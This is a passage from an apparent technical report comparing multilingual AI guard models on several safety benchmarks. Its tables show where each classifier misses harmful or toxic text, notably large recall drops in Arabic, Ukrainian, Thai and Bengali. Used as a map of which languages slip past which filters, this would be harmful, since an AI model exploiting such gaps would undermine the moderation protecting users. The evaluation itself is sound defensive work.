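The check also mixed training and test data in equal parts, so it covers only about 25 test items per language. Cheaper open translation models produced the training translations, which were uneven in quality. When Kumar and colleagues tried these models on the test conversations, GPT-4o rated the better model's Chinese translations as entirely correct for 70% of prompts and 48% of replies. The actual test translations may therefore be better than the average score of 81 suggests, but the sample is too small to show this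 for any one language.

Given these results, a gap of about 3 F1 points between English and another language could come from translation errors alone. A very high F1 also shows agreement with the test's labels rather than with people, who don't agree with each other that closely.

### Scores on prompts

The table gives the AAIG team's F1 scores for prompt classification. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest scores among the eight languages other than English that the team reports separately. The average covers all 17 languages. The last column, calculated from the team's figures, is the English score minus the average score for the other 16 languages.

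| Model | English | Best other language | Worst other language | Average | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 56.6 | 49.3 (Spanish) | 40.5 (Arabic) | 47.2 | 10.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74.4 | 65.9 (Spanish) | 58.2 (Arabic) | 62.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.8 | 70.9 (Spanish, French) | 64.0 (Japanese) | 68.5 | 8.8 |
| WildGuard | 88.8 | 83.1 (Spanish) | 52.8 (Arabic) | 74.7 | 15.6 |
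| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 86.7 | 84.1 (Spanish) | 80.8 (Japanese) | 82.6 | 4.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.2 | 84.2 (Spanish) | 81.7 (Korean) | 82.9 | 4.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.2 | 86.9 (Spanish) | 83.8 (Korean) | 85.8 | 2.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 88.9 | 87.0 (Spanish) | 84.1 (Korean) | 86.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 89.8 | 87.2 (Spanish, Russian) | 85.7 (Japanese) | 86.6 | 3.4 |

Every model scores highest in English. For PolyGuard, YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard in strict mode, the gap between English and the other languages is so small that translation errors could account for most of it. The two Llama Guard models, ShieldGemma and WildGuard lose 9 to 16 points on average outside English, far more than translation errors could plausibly explain, especially since the other models were tested on the same translations.

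A guard model's English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. WildGuard scores within a point of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard's strict mode in English, but 33 points below both in Arabic. Version 2 of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, which the AAIG team also tested, falls even further, from 82.6 in English to 42.8 in Japanese.

These scores measure how well gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text, unlike the exam results in OpenAI's own report. The model's gap of 4.5 points is modest. The AAIG team used the annotation rules from the team's own training data as the model's policy, and another policy might give different results.

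The full results by language are as follows, again as F1 for prompts.

| Language | Shield-Gemma | Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 3 | Wild-Guard | Qwen3-Guard, loose | gpt-oss-safeguard | YuFeng-XGuard | Poly-Guard | Qwen3-Guard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 49.3 | 65.9 | 70.9 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Russian | 49.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 81.0 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
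| French | 48.2 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Chinese | 48.4 | 62.5 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Italian | 47.5 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Korean | 44.9 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| Japanese | 47.6 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| Arabic | 40.5 | 58.2 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 85.3 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
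| Average of the eight others | 45.2 | 60.8 | 68.2 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 86.4 |

Official support for a language again predicts little about how well a model scores in it. Meta lists Italian but not Russian as a supported language for both Llama Guard models, yet both score higher in Russian than in Italian. Llama Guard 4 scores lower than Llama Guard 3 in every row of the table and in English.

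Smaller models' scores drop more outside English. In strict mode, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scores 88.3 in English, 1.5 points behind the 8-billion-parameter version, but it is almost 4 points behind on average in the other languages.

#### The languages in the last row

The last row pools Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai, so any of these could be a model's worst language. For the strongest models, the average tightly limits how low any of the eight could score. If none of them scores higher than Spanish, none can score below about 77 for PolyGuard or 81 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

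WildGuard's pooled score of 70.5 probably includes some very low scores for individual languages. Six of the eight languages are European, and the other two are Hindi and Thai. If WildGuard did as well in all six European languages as it did in Italian, then Hindi and Thai would average only 39. Even if the six averaged 75, Hindi and Thai would average 57.

#### Agreement between testers

The AAIG team developed one of the competing models, and Qwen3Guard comes from another team at the same company. Other testers' results suggest that these ties didn't distort the AAIG team's scores much. Kumar and colleagues measured an average F1 of 68.0 for Llama Guard 3 and 87.1 for PolyGuard, within about a point of the AAIG team's 68.5 and 86.0. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail built into the chatbot itself, reports 86.9 for PolyGuard, the highest prompt score in its comparison, and 83.5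 for its own guardrail.

Kumar and colleagues also tested several older models that the AAIG team left out. Averaged over the 17 languages, prompt F1 was 60.9 for Llama Guard 2, 62.6 for DuoGuard and 66.5 for NVIDIA's Aegis-Defensive.

### Which models had seen similar data

PolyGuard has an advantage on this test because most of its training data is translated from WildGuardMix's training portion, and the test is translated from WildGuardMix's test portion. The individual conversations differ, but their style, topics and labelling rules are the same. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the test "in-distribution" for their model.

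Retraining the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard on real conversations alone, without the translated WildGuardMix data, lowered its average score on PolyGuardPrompts from 83.8 to 64.7. Its average on four other multilingual collections barely changed, from 74.9 to 74.6. Much of PolyGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 on PolyGuardPrompts therefore probably comes from training on data from the same source as the test. The smallest PolyGuard, with half a billion parameters, scores 83.8 on the prompts, 16 points more than Llama Guard 3 in the same comparison, and greater skill in the 17 languages is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

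WildGuard has the same advantage, but only in English, because it was trained on the English originals. Its English score is probably higher than it would be on unfamiliar prompts, which makes the gap between English and other languages look larger. This can't explain all of the gap, because WildGuard also scores 30 points lower in Arabic than in Spanish, and both sets are translations of the same English prompts.

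The other models' prior exposure to the test is harder to judge. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists 49,550 WildGuard records among the examples that guided the wording of its synthetic training prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes a multilingual model trained on PolyGuard's training data and then on added examples modelled on its failures on PolyGuardPrompts itself, so its score is not evidence of how it would do on new data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't name the public collections that supplied its training prompts, so Qwen3Guard may or may not have had a similar advantage.

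Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard use the same list of harm categories, so different categories alone don't explain the Llama Guard models' low scores. Models that share a list can still differ in how serious a request must be before they assign it to a category. Qwen3Guard gains 4 points on average when it counts "controversial" prompts as harmful, which is consistent with the test's labels being strict. A permissive model would lose points on such a test in every language, including English.

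#### An older check in European languages

GuardBench, a 2024 benchmark that combines 40 safety datasets, has a public leaderboard with F1 scores on more than 30,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The leaderboard covers Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma but predates Llama Guard 4, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard.

| Model | GuardBench: English | GuardBench: average of French, Italian and Spanish | PolyGuardPrompts: English | PolyGuardPrompts: average of French, Italian and Spanish |
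|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 70.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 77.4 | 71.4 | 56.6 | 48.3 |

The drop from English to the larger European languages looks more stable across the two tests than the scores themselves. It is 5 and 7 points for Llama Guard 3, and 6 and 8 points for ShieldGemma. But ShieldGemma scores more than 20 points higher on GuardBench than on PolyGuardPrompts in the three languages other than English, and almost as much higher in English. Its average of 47.2 on PolyGuardPrompts should therefore not be treated as a general measure of how well it detects harmful prompts.

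### Scores on replies

Two teams at Alibaba report F1 by language for the replies in PolyGuardPrompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also lists the prompts as a test, but gives no scores by language for them. In the table, "worst" again means the lowest score among the eight languages other than English that are reported separately.

| Model | AAIG team: English | Worst | Average | Qwen team: English | Worst | Average |
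|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 43.4 | 35.8 (Arabic) | 41.0 | 51.3 | 43.6 (Arabic) | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.0 | 46.7 (Arabic) | 54.7 | 66.4 | 46.8 (Arabic) | 53.4 |
| WildGuard | 75.5 | 47.7 (Arabic) | 66.1 | 74.5 | 44.4 (Arabic) | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.3 | 63.7 (Arabic, Chinese) | 66.3 | 69.7 | 62.6 (Arabic) | 65.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 75.7 | 73.3 (Arabic) | 74.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
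| PolyGuard 7B | 79.1 | 73.3 (French) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 70.4 (Chinese, Russian) | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 79.3 | 77.3 (Italian) | 78.0 | 78.4 | 76.6 (Chinese) | 77.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 81.4 | 77.8 (Italian) | 79.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The Qwen team reports an average of 77.6 for its 8-billion-parameter model, but that figure again mixes scores from the two modes. The 77.2 here is calculated from the strict scores alone.

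The two teams agree closely, except on ShieldGemma. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives all seven rival models, including Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, the same scores as the Qwen team to the decimal in every language, so it almost certainly reprints that team's results rather than adding a third set of measurements. *PGuard* gives YuFeng-XGuard 79.3 on replies, the highest score in its comparison and almost identical to the AAIG team's 79.2.

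The models differ from each other about as much on replies as on prompts, but their accuracy generally varies less between languages on replies. In the AAIG team's results, Llama Guard 3's gap between languages shrinks from 8.8 points on prompts to 4.3 on replies, and ShieldGemma's from 10.5 to 2.8. Llama Guard 4 is the main exception, with a gap of about 12 points on both. Arabic is still the worst language for most of the weaker models.

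On Meta's own test, Llama Guard 3 had the opposite result, with a larger gap on replies than on prompts. Part of the explanation may be that few of the replies in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* puts the share at 16.6%, so safe replies outnumber harmful ones by five to one, and even a low false positive rate has a large effect on F1. At this share, a model with 90% recall and an 8% false positive rate has an F1 of about 78, and so does a model with 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate. A model can therefore have almost equal F1 scores in two languages while its recall differs by 20 points.

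*HaloGuard 2.0* reports that its model misses 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi, the language with the largest drop in recall. Both Alibaba teams pool Hindi with seven other languages into a single average, which can hide a drop like this. The raters in the human check gave Hindi the highest translation score, so poor translation is not an obvious explanation.

### Languages outside the test

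PolyGuardPrompts covers the same 17 languages as PolyGuard, all fairly well resourced. Kumar and colleagues say they left out low-resource languages because they lacked good enough multilingual models for them. Their method would be hard to extend to these languages because it depends on machine translation, which is least reliable when text is scarce.

A gap of 3 points on this test is therefore weak evidence about accuracy in Bengali or Swahili. WildGuard's score falls from 83.1 in Spanish to 52.8 in Arabic, even though both languages are fairly well resourced. PolyGuard avoids that fall on this test, but its training data covered all 17 languages.

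The prompts are also translated from English, so they contain few of the local insults, political disputes and mixed languages that appear when people write to a chatbot in Hindi or Thai. A guard model that recognises a translated request for bomb instructions may still miss a threat that only a local reader would understand.

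## Comparisons on toxic text in about 30 languages

RTP-LX, a test set from Microsoft, consists mainly of toxic sentences from an internet forum rather than requests to a chatbot. Professional translators adapted the sentences to each language, and native speakers then labelled each language separately. It covers languages that PolyGuardPrompts leaves out, including Indonesian, Turkish, Hebrew and Swahili.

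### How speakers adapted and scored the prompts

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) starts with 1,000 English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of nearly 100,000 Reddit sentences, each split into an opening, called the prompt, and a completion. Half of the chosen prompts are openly toxic. The other half received lower toxicity scores from Perspective, an automatic scorer, but had toxic completions.

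One professional translator per language then adapted the prompts. The translators also saw the completions so that they could preserve the original intent. The researchers encouraged them to replace American references with local ones, so George Washington might become Toussaint Louverture in Haitian French. The researchers don't know how many prompts changed in this way. Much of the set is still about American subjects because the translators kept many references that readers elsewhere would recognise, such as those to Donald Trump.

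To make up for this, the team added 50 to 100 prompts for each language except English. These had to be offensive in the local culture, hard to translate into English and free of swear words, which a simple word filter could catch. In Thailand, for instance, even a neutral question about the role of a monarch can lead to answers that offend readers. Some of the extra material in Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese came from existing datasets.

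Three annotators per language, none of them translators, scored each prompt for overall toxicity from 1 to 5. They also scored seven specific harms, such as insults, violence and microaggressions, from 1 to 3. Their agreement averaged 0.62 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large differences in score more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

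F1 requires two labels, so the five-point scale has to be split into safe and harmful. Kumar and colleagues counted every prompt with a toxicity score above 1 as harmful, so only prompts with the lowest possible score are safe, and a mildly rude remark gets the same label as a death threat. Because the researchers had picked the prompts for their toxicity, the vast majority are labeled harmful.

This makes high F1 scores hard to interpret, because a model that flags everything could outscore most guard models. A low F1 is more informative, because on such a set it almost always means the model misses most of the toxic prompts.

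De Wynter and colleagues searched the prompts for words from a published list of toxic terms and found a match in 24% of them on average, ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. A guard model that catches less than a quarter of the toxic prompts therefore does no better than a typical word list.

#### Which languages the set covers

Microsoft's GitHub page for *RTP-LX* lists 27 languages in the first full release, with Chinese in two scripts. Microsoft added 11 more in August 2024. Ten of the 38 languages, including Vietnamese, Romanian and Welsh, lack the culture-specific prompts, according to a copy of the later project page on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Recent tests of guard models report results for 40 languages, probably because they count some scripts and regional variants separately.

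### Scores by language

The table gives the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*'s F1 scores for prompts. "Others" is the average of the 30 remaining languages. Nemotron v2 is NVIDIA's older guard model, and Qwen3Guard is the 8-billion-parameter version in strict mode.

| Language | Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 3 | Wild-Guard | Nemotron v2 | Shield-Gemma 9B | Shield-Gemma 27B | Poly-Guard 7B | Qwen3-Guard, strict |
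|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.6 | 50.0 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| Chinese | 35.1 | 47.4 | 80.6 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 89.1 | 90.6 |
| Spanish | 29.5 | 48.3 | 80.3 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| French | 36.2 | 49.4 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 73.6 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| Italian | 32.7 | 46.2 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 88.0 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 48.9 | 63.9 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 74.1 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
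| Japanese | 50.2 | 49.2 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| Korean | 42.1 | 46.6 | 52.9 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| Indonesian | 40.7 | 50.7 | 41.5 | 34.9 | 61.8 | 66.7 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Arabic | 44.4 | 46.6 | 17.3 | 21.1 | 50.9 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| Others | 42.7 | 46.0 | 37.5 | 35.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 | 78.6 | 83.9 |

The English scores for PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 are within 2 points of Kumar and colleagues' measurements, so the two teams probably used the same cut-off for harmful prompts. *OpenGuardrails* reprints the scores of the other developers' models unchanged, although its loose-mode figures for Qwen3Guard conflict with the original.

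OpenGuardrails' own model averages 97.3, with 90.5 in English and 99.0 in Arabic. But a model that flags every prompt would also score 99.0 in Arabic if 98% of the Arabic prompts count as harmful.

### The gap and the level

The gap between a model's English score and its score in other languages means little without the English score itself, as WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 show. The next table compares each model's English score with its average for the 30 other languages. The last two columns give the lowest recall possible for each F1 score.

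| Model | Gap, English minus others | Retention | Minimum recall, English | Minimum recall, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | −5.1 | 114% | 23% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.0 | 92% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 8.2 | 91% | 85% | 72% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 12.6 | 86% | 84% | 65% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 17.9 | 76% | 61% | 41% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 24.2 | 68% | 61% | 35% |
| WildGuard | 56.4 | 40% | 89% | 23% |
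| Nemotron v2 | 59.7 | 37% | 91% | 22% |

Llama Guard 3 keeps 92% of its English score in the other languages, while WildGuard keeps only 40%. But Llama Guard 3's English score is already low, as it catches only about a third of the toxic prompts. WildGuard catches at least 89% in English but only about 10% in Arabic, which is no better than the word list does in Japanese, the list's worst language.

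Whether to choose WildGuard over Llama Guard 3 depends on which languages the users write in. WildGuard has a much higher F1 in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian, and a slightly higher one in Japanese and Korean, so an operator whose users write in English and Spanish could reasonably prefer it. It isn't reliable enough for Arabic-speaking users, which can't be predicted from its English score. WildGuard can recognise toxic text, so adding data in the languages missing from its training might fix much of the problem.

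Llama Guard 3 performs similarly in every language, and poorly if the aim is to block abuse. More training data in Arabic or Indonesian would not help much by itself, because the model lets through most toxic text in English too. It beats WildGuard in Arabic, in Indonesian and on the average of the other languages, but it probably still misses about two thirds of the toxic prompts there.

Llama Guard 4 has the best retention in the table and the lowest English score. Its F1 is almost 13 points higher in Japanese than in English, but that doesn't make it a good choice for either language. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard's strict mode are the only models here that combine high scores in English with fairly high scores in other languages.

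The two versions of ShieldGemma score almost the same in English, but the larger one scores 9 points higher in Arabic and 7 points higher in the other languages. An operator who tested both only in English would see no reason to use the larger model.

#### What the average hides

The average for the 30 other languages combines German, Dutch and Portuguese with Swahili and Welsh, so some languages may have very low scores that the average doesn't show. WildGuard's scores for the named languages other than English range from 17 to 81, so the scores behind its average of 37.5 probably vary about as much.

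De Wynter and colleagues compared resource tiers, using the classes of Joshi and colleagues, but mostly for general chat models. Every model they tested agreed less with the human annotators on low-resource languages than on high-resource ones, by up to about 10%. However, their low-resource languages generally have more resources than those in other studies. Most of the languages in RTP-LX are in the top three of the six classes, and they call the lowest of these three "low-resource", which puts Danish, Hebrew and Thai in that group. Swahili is one of the few languages in the set from a lower class.

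#### How much the test itself contributes

Unlike PolyGuardPrompts, RTP-LX has separate annotators for each language, who may differ in what they find offensive. This captures local judgements better, but the share of prompts labelled harmful can vary between languages, and F1 can vary with it.

The culture-specific prompts also make the test harder outside English, but they can explain only a small part of the largest gaps. They make up at most about 9% of the prompts in a language. Missing all of them would lower F1 by about 5 points for a model with WildGuard's English recall, but WildGuard's F1 is 77 points lower in Arabic than in English. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard lose only a few points in several languages, and these prompts could account for much of that loss.

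### A second test, with replies

*YuFeng-XGuard*, from Alibaba's AAIG team, tested most of the same models again, along with several newer ones. It also tested them on the completions in RTP-LX, which it treats as replies. The table gives F1 for both tasks.

| Model | Prompts: English | Arabic | Others | Replies: English | Arabic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.0 | 44.4 | 45.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
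| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.9 | 46.6 | 45.5 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| WildGuard | 88.8 | 20.5 | 43.3 | 82.2 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| Nemotron v2 | 87.8 | 26.6 | 41.1 | 93.6 | 70.3 | 80.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 84.1 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 85.6 | 78.3 | 71.4 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 85.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.5 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 87.7 | 84.1 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 |
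| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 76.0 | 42.7 | 43.8 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 86.1 | 88.7 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 79.5 |

On prompts, the pattern is the same but less extreme. WildGuard's score in the other languages is 49% of its English score instead of 40%, and Llama Guard 3's is 83% instead of 92%. Among the newer models, gpt-oss-safeguard scores 14 points lower in the other languages than in English, and YuFeng-XGuard scores 8 points lower. Of the named languages, both score lowest in Indonesian (75.2 and 79.1), as do PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard.

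On average, the two teams' scores differ most in English, by about 6 points, though ShieldGemma's scores differ by 10 points in Arabic and Nemotron v2's by 12 in Chinese. In English, the four models that scored above 90 in the Qwen team's test score 4 to 8 points lower in the AAIG team's, while ShieldGemma and the two Llama Guard models score 5 to 8 points higher. A stricter definition of "harmful" for the English prompts could explain both changes. If the AAIG team counted fewer mild prompts as harmful, models that flag almost everything would have more false positives, and models that flag only the worst text would miss less. Whatever the cause, the English baseline is uncertain by several points, and so is every gap measured against it.

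#### Severe and mild toxicity

WildGuard's Arabic score rises from 20.5 on prompts to 78.0 on replies. The minimum recall implied by the score rises from 11% to 64%, so a difference in the share of harmful texts between the two sets can't explain the improvement. WildGuard can evidently recognise a lot of toxic Arabic.

The likely reason is that the replies are more extreme. De Wynter and colleagues generated the toxic completions with GPT-4, and Microsoft describes them as far more toxic than the prompts. The prompts are also fragments, and the researchers selected half of them because the toxic part comes later. A guard model may detect an explicit slur or threat in many languages but milder hostility only in its strongest languages. If so, the same model will show a much larger gap between languages on mild text than on severe text.

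On replies in the other languages, strict mode has a lower F1 than loose mode (79.5 against 86.7). Strict mode can't have lower recall, so the difference must come from additional false positives. On prompts in those languages, strict mode scores almost twice as high as loose mode, but the set has so few safe prompts that false positives barely lower the score. An operator who chose strict mode based on the prompt scores might be surprised by how much harmless text it blocks.

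### Ukrainian, Thai and Portuguese text

Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested Llama Guard 3 in 2024 on samples of 500 texts from public datasets and found that it missed much of the harmful content. Kumar and colleagues extended this test to more guard models and used the full datasets. Three of the datasets contain toxic text in languages other than English, namely Ukrainian, Thai (tweets) and Portuguese. People wrote or collected these texts separately in each language rather than translating a shared set.

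The table shows recall on the harmful texts. The English columns cover a general collection of toxic text and a dataset from Jigsaw, Google's unit that works on online abuse.

| Model | English, general | English, Jigsaw | Portuguese | Ukrainian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.7% | 20.7% | 53.5% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.0% | 27.2% | 53.8% | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| MD-Judge | 68.5% | 73.4% | 56.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
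| DuoGuard | 93.7% | 93.2% | 74.2% | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 80.3% | 79.3% | 86.5% | 62.8% | 67.3% |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 89.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 59.2% | 37.2% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 85.3% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 65.2% | 46.5% |

Llama Guard 3 catches about one in ten toxic texts in both Ukrainian and Thai, even though Thai is one of its supported languages and Ukrainian is not. The gap between languages is extreme for DuoGuard, which finds 94% of the toxic text in the general English set but less than 1% in Ukrainian.

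The test sets differ in more than language. Llama Guard 3 has higher recall in Portuguese than in English, and Llama Guard 2 has much higher recall, probably because the Portuguese texts are more explicit. The Thai tweets seem to be hard for almost every system. Google's commercial moderation service has a recall of at least 95% on the English and Portuguese sets in the table and 87% in Ukrainian, but only 42% in Thai. PolyGuard's 46.5% in Thai therefore looks less like a weakness specific to that model.

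Comparisons within a column are safer. In Ukrainian, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard catches almost seven times as much toxic text as Llama Guard 3, although Ukrainian isn't among PolyGuard's 17 languages. PolyGuard's training in Russian, Polish and Czech may have helped. The smaller PolyGuard catches slightly more than the larger one in English but 6 points less in Ukrainian and 9 points less in Thai, which again suggests that a larger model helps most outside English.

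A test that measures only recall does not penalize a model for flagging harmless text, however. Aegis-Defensive has the highest recall in Thai, at 67%, although its developers trained it mainly on English data. It may have learned something general about toxicity, or it may simply flag a lot of text. On PolyGuardPrompts, where false positives lower the score, its F1 was slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's. An operator would need to know its false positive rate on ordinary Thai tweets before choosing it for its recall.

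### Policy or language?

One objection to these tests is that Llama Guard's developers never meant it to block plain rudeness. Its categories include violent crimes and hate, but an ordinary insult to one person may not fall under any of them. If so, a model that allows an insult in Thai is applying its policy correctly, and its low recall is not evidence that it understands Thai poorly. *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, from the Allen Institute for AI, similarly concludes that toxicity and safety are related but distinct concepts that need separate solutions.

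Other developers' policies are broader. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists insults and offensive language among the harms its model should detect, and *YuFeng-XGuard* has a category for abusive curses. These models should therefore score higher than Llama Guard on RTP-LX, even if they all handled every language equally well.

De Wynter and colleagues' experiment supports the objection for the first Llama Guard. They gave every model instructions that defined insults and the other harms, but Llama Guard still missed the insults. It also flagged almost none of the harmless completions. Its training had apparently made it permissive about this kind of text, and new instructions didn't change that.

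Policy is also the best explanation for Llama Guard 3's low scores on RTP-LX. The model scores 50.0 in English and between 46 and 51 in the nine other named languages, and these scores should differ more if it failed to understand some of the languages. The list of categories can't be the whole explanation, though, because PolyGuard uses the same list and scores 91.2 in English. As on PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard probably flags milder text than Llama Guard 3 does.

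Policy can't explain the largest gaps between languages. WildGuard and DuoGuard flag about 90% or more of the toxic text in English, so their policies cover it. The same policies should apply in Arabic and Ukrainian, where the two models miss nearly all of it. Most of the Arabic prompts in RTP-LX are adapted from the English ones.

The two explanations can also overlap. If Llama Guard 3 flags only the most explicit third of the prompts, its steady scores show that it recognises explicit abuse in many languages, but not how well it would judge milder text under a stricter policy. WildGuard's much better results on severe Arabic replies suggest that the language gap would appear in milder text. Lowering Llama Guard 3's threshold to catch more insults might therefore work better in English than in Arabic.

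This doesn't explain why Llama Guard 3's recall is about 10% in Ukrainian and Thai. The texts may be milder than the English ones, the model may understand them less well, or both. An operator who wants to allow rudeness has no reason to reject the model over these figures. But not every low score in the test by Kumar and colleagues is acceptable under such a policy. Llama Guard 3 also caught only 29% of Salad-Data, an English set that includes requests for harmful help.

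## How much harmful-prompt recall falls outside English

A low score on toxic text may only mean that a guard model's policy allows rudeness. That explanation is less likely for requests for help with crimes, weapons or self-harm, because nearly every policy covers them. Several test sets consist wholly or mostly of harmful requests, so recall can be derived from F1.

### SimpleSafetyTests in six languages

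SimpleSafetyTests is a set of 100 short, plainly harmful English requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated it into five languages with Google Translate, and professional translators checked a tenth of the items. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* mainly presents their new guard model, trained on 1,000 examples, but it also reports F1 scores for five existing guards. One of these, GuardReasoner, is an English-trained model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a label.

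Because the set contains no safe requests, the F1 scores convert exactly to recall. Llama Guard 3-1B has an F1 of 0.7578 in Bengali, so its recall is 0.7578 / (2 − 0.7578) = 0.61, or 61 of the 100 requests. Every score in the paper converts to a whole number of requests, so the scores must be F1 for the harmful class, although the paper describes its main metric as macro F1.

| Recall on SimpleSafetyTests | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi | Bengali |
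|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 98% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 88% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 98% | 94% | 90% | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 52% | 48% | 45% | 43% | 44% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83% | 82% | 87% | 78% | 79% | 74% |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 97% | 96% | 95% | 91% | 95% | 85% |

The two versions of Llama Guard 3 have the same recall in English, but in Bengali the smaller one misses 39 requests and the larger one misses 9. Meta supports Hindi but not Bengali, and the smaller model does much better in Hindi.

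A set of 100 items allows only rough estimates. An observed recall of 61% is compatible with a true recall of about 51% to 70% on similar requests, and 98% with 93% to 99%. Treating the English and Bengali results as separate samples gives these 95% margins:

| Model | Fall in recall, English to Bengali | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 37 points | ±10 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 7 points | ±6 |
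| ShieldGemma 2B | 17 points | ±14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9 points | ±11 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 12 points | ±8 |

The true margins are probably smaller, because both languages use the same requests and a model tends to miss the same ones in each. Even so, only Llama Guard 3-1B's fall is far outside the margin. The margins don't account for translation errors, and a check of a tenth of the items could easily miss a few of these errors.

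Chen and colleagues also tested the models on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, two sets that include safe prompts. From English to Bengali, Llama Guard 3-8B's macro F1 falls by about 5 points on each set, and the 1B version's falls by 7 and 10 points, respectively. ShieldGemma 2B's macro F1 doesn't fall on either set, although its recall on SimpleSafetyTests falls by 17 points. Its macro F1 is only about 55 to 57 in English, which leaves little room for a drop. Chen and colleagues don't report the threshold they used for ShieldGemma, and a lower one would raise its recall in every language.

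### MultiJail

MultiJail is a harder test than SimpleSafetyTests, which is easy. Deng and colleagues took 15 of MultiJail's 315 prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, where people had tried to get harmful replies out of a chatbot. A second group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations, with a target pass rate of over 97%. The nine languages include three from each CommonCrawl tier, with Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in the lowest.

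Kumar and colleagues tested eight open guard models in all ten languages. They thought some of the prompts were harmless, so they had GPT-4o label each one as harmful or safe. The table uses the labels GPT-4o gave when prompted with Llama Guard 3's instructions, so the conversion gives only a lower bound on recall.

| Model | F1, English | F1, nine other languages | Minimum recall, English | Minimum recall, nine other languages |
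|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 77.5 | 62.4 | 63% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.9 | 78.1 | 67% | 64% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 90.9 | 79.5 | 83% | 66% |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 84% | 24% |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 80% | 26% |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 94.4 | 73.6 | 89% | 58% |
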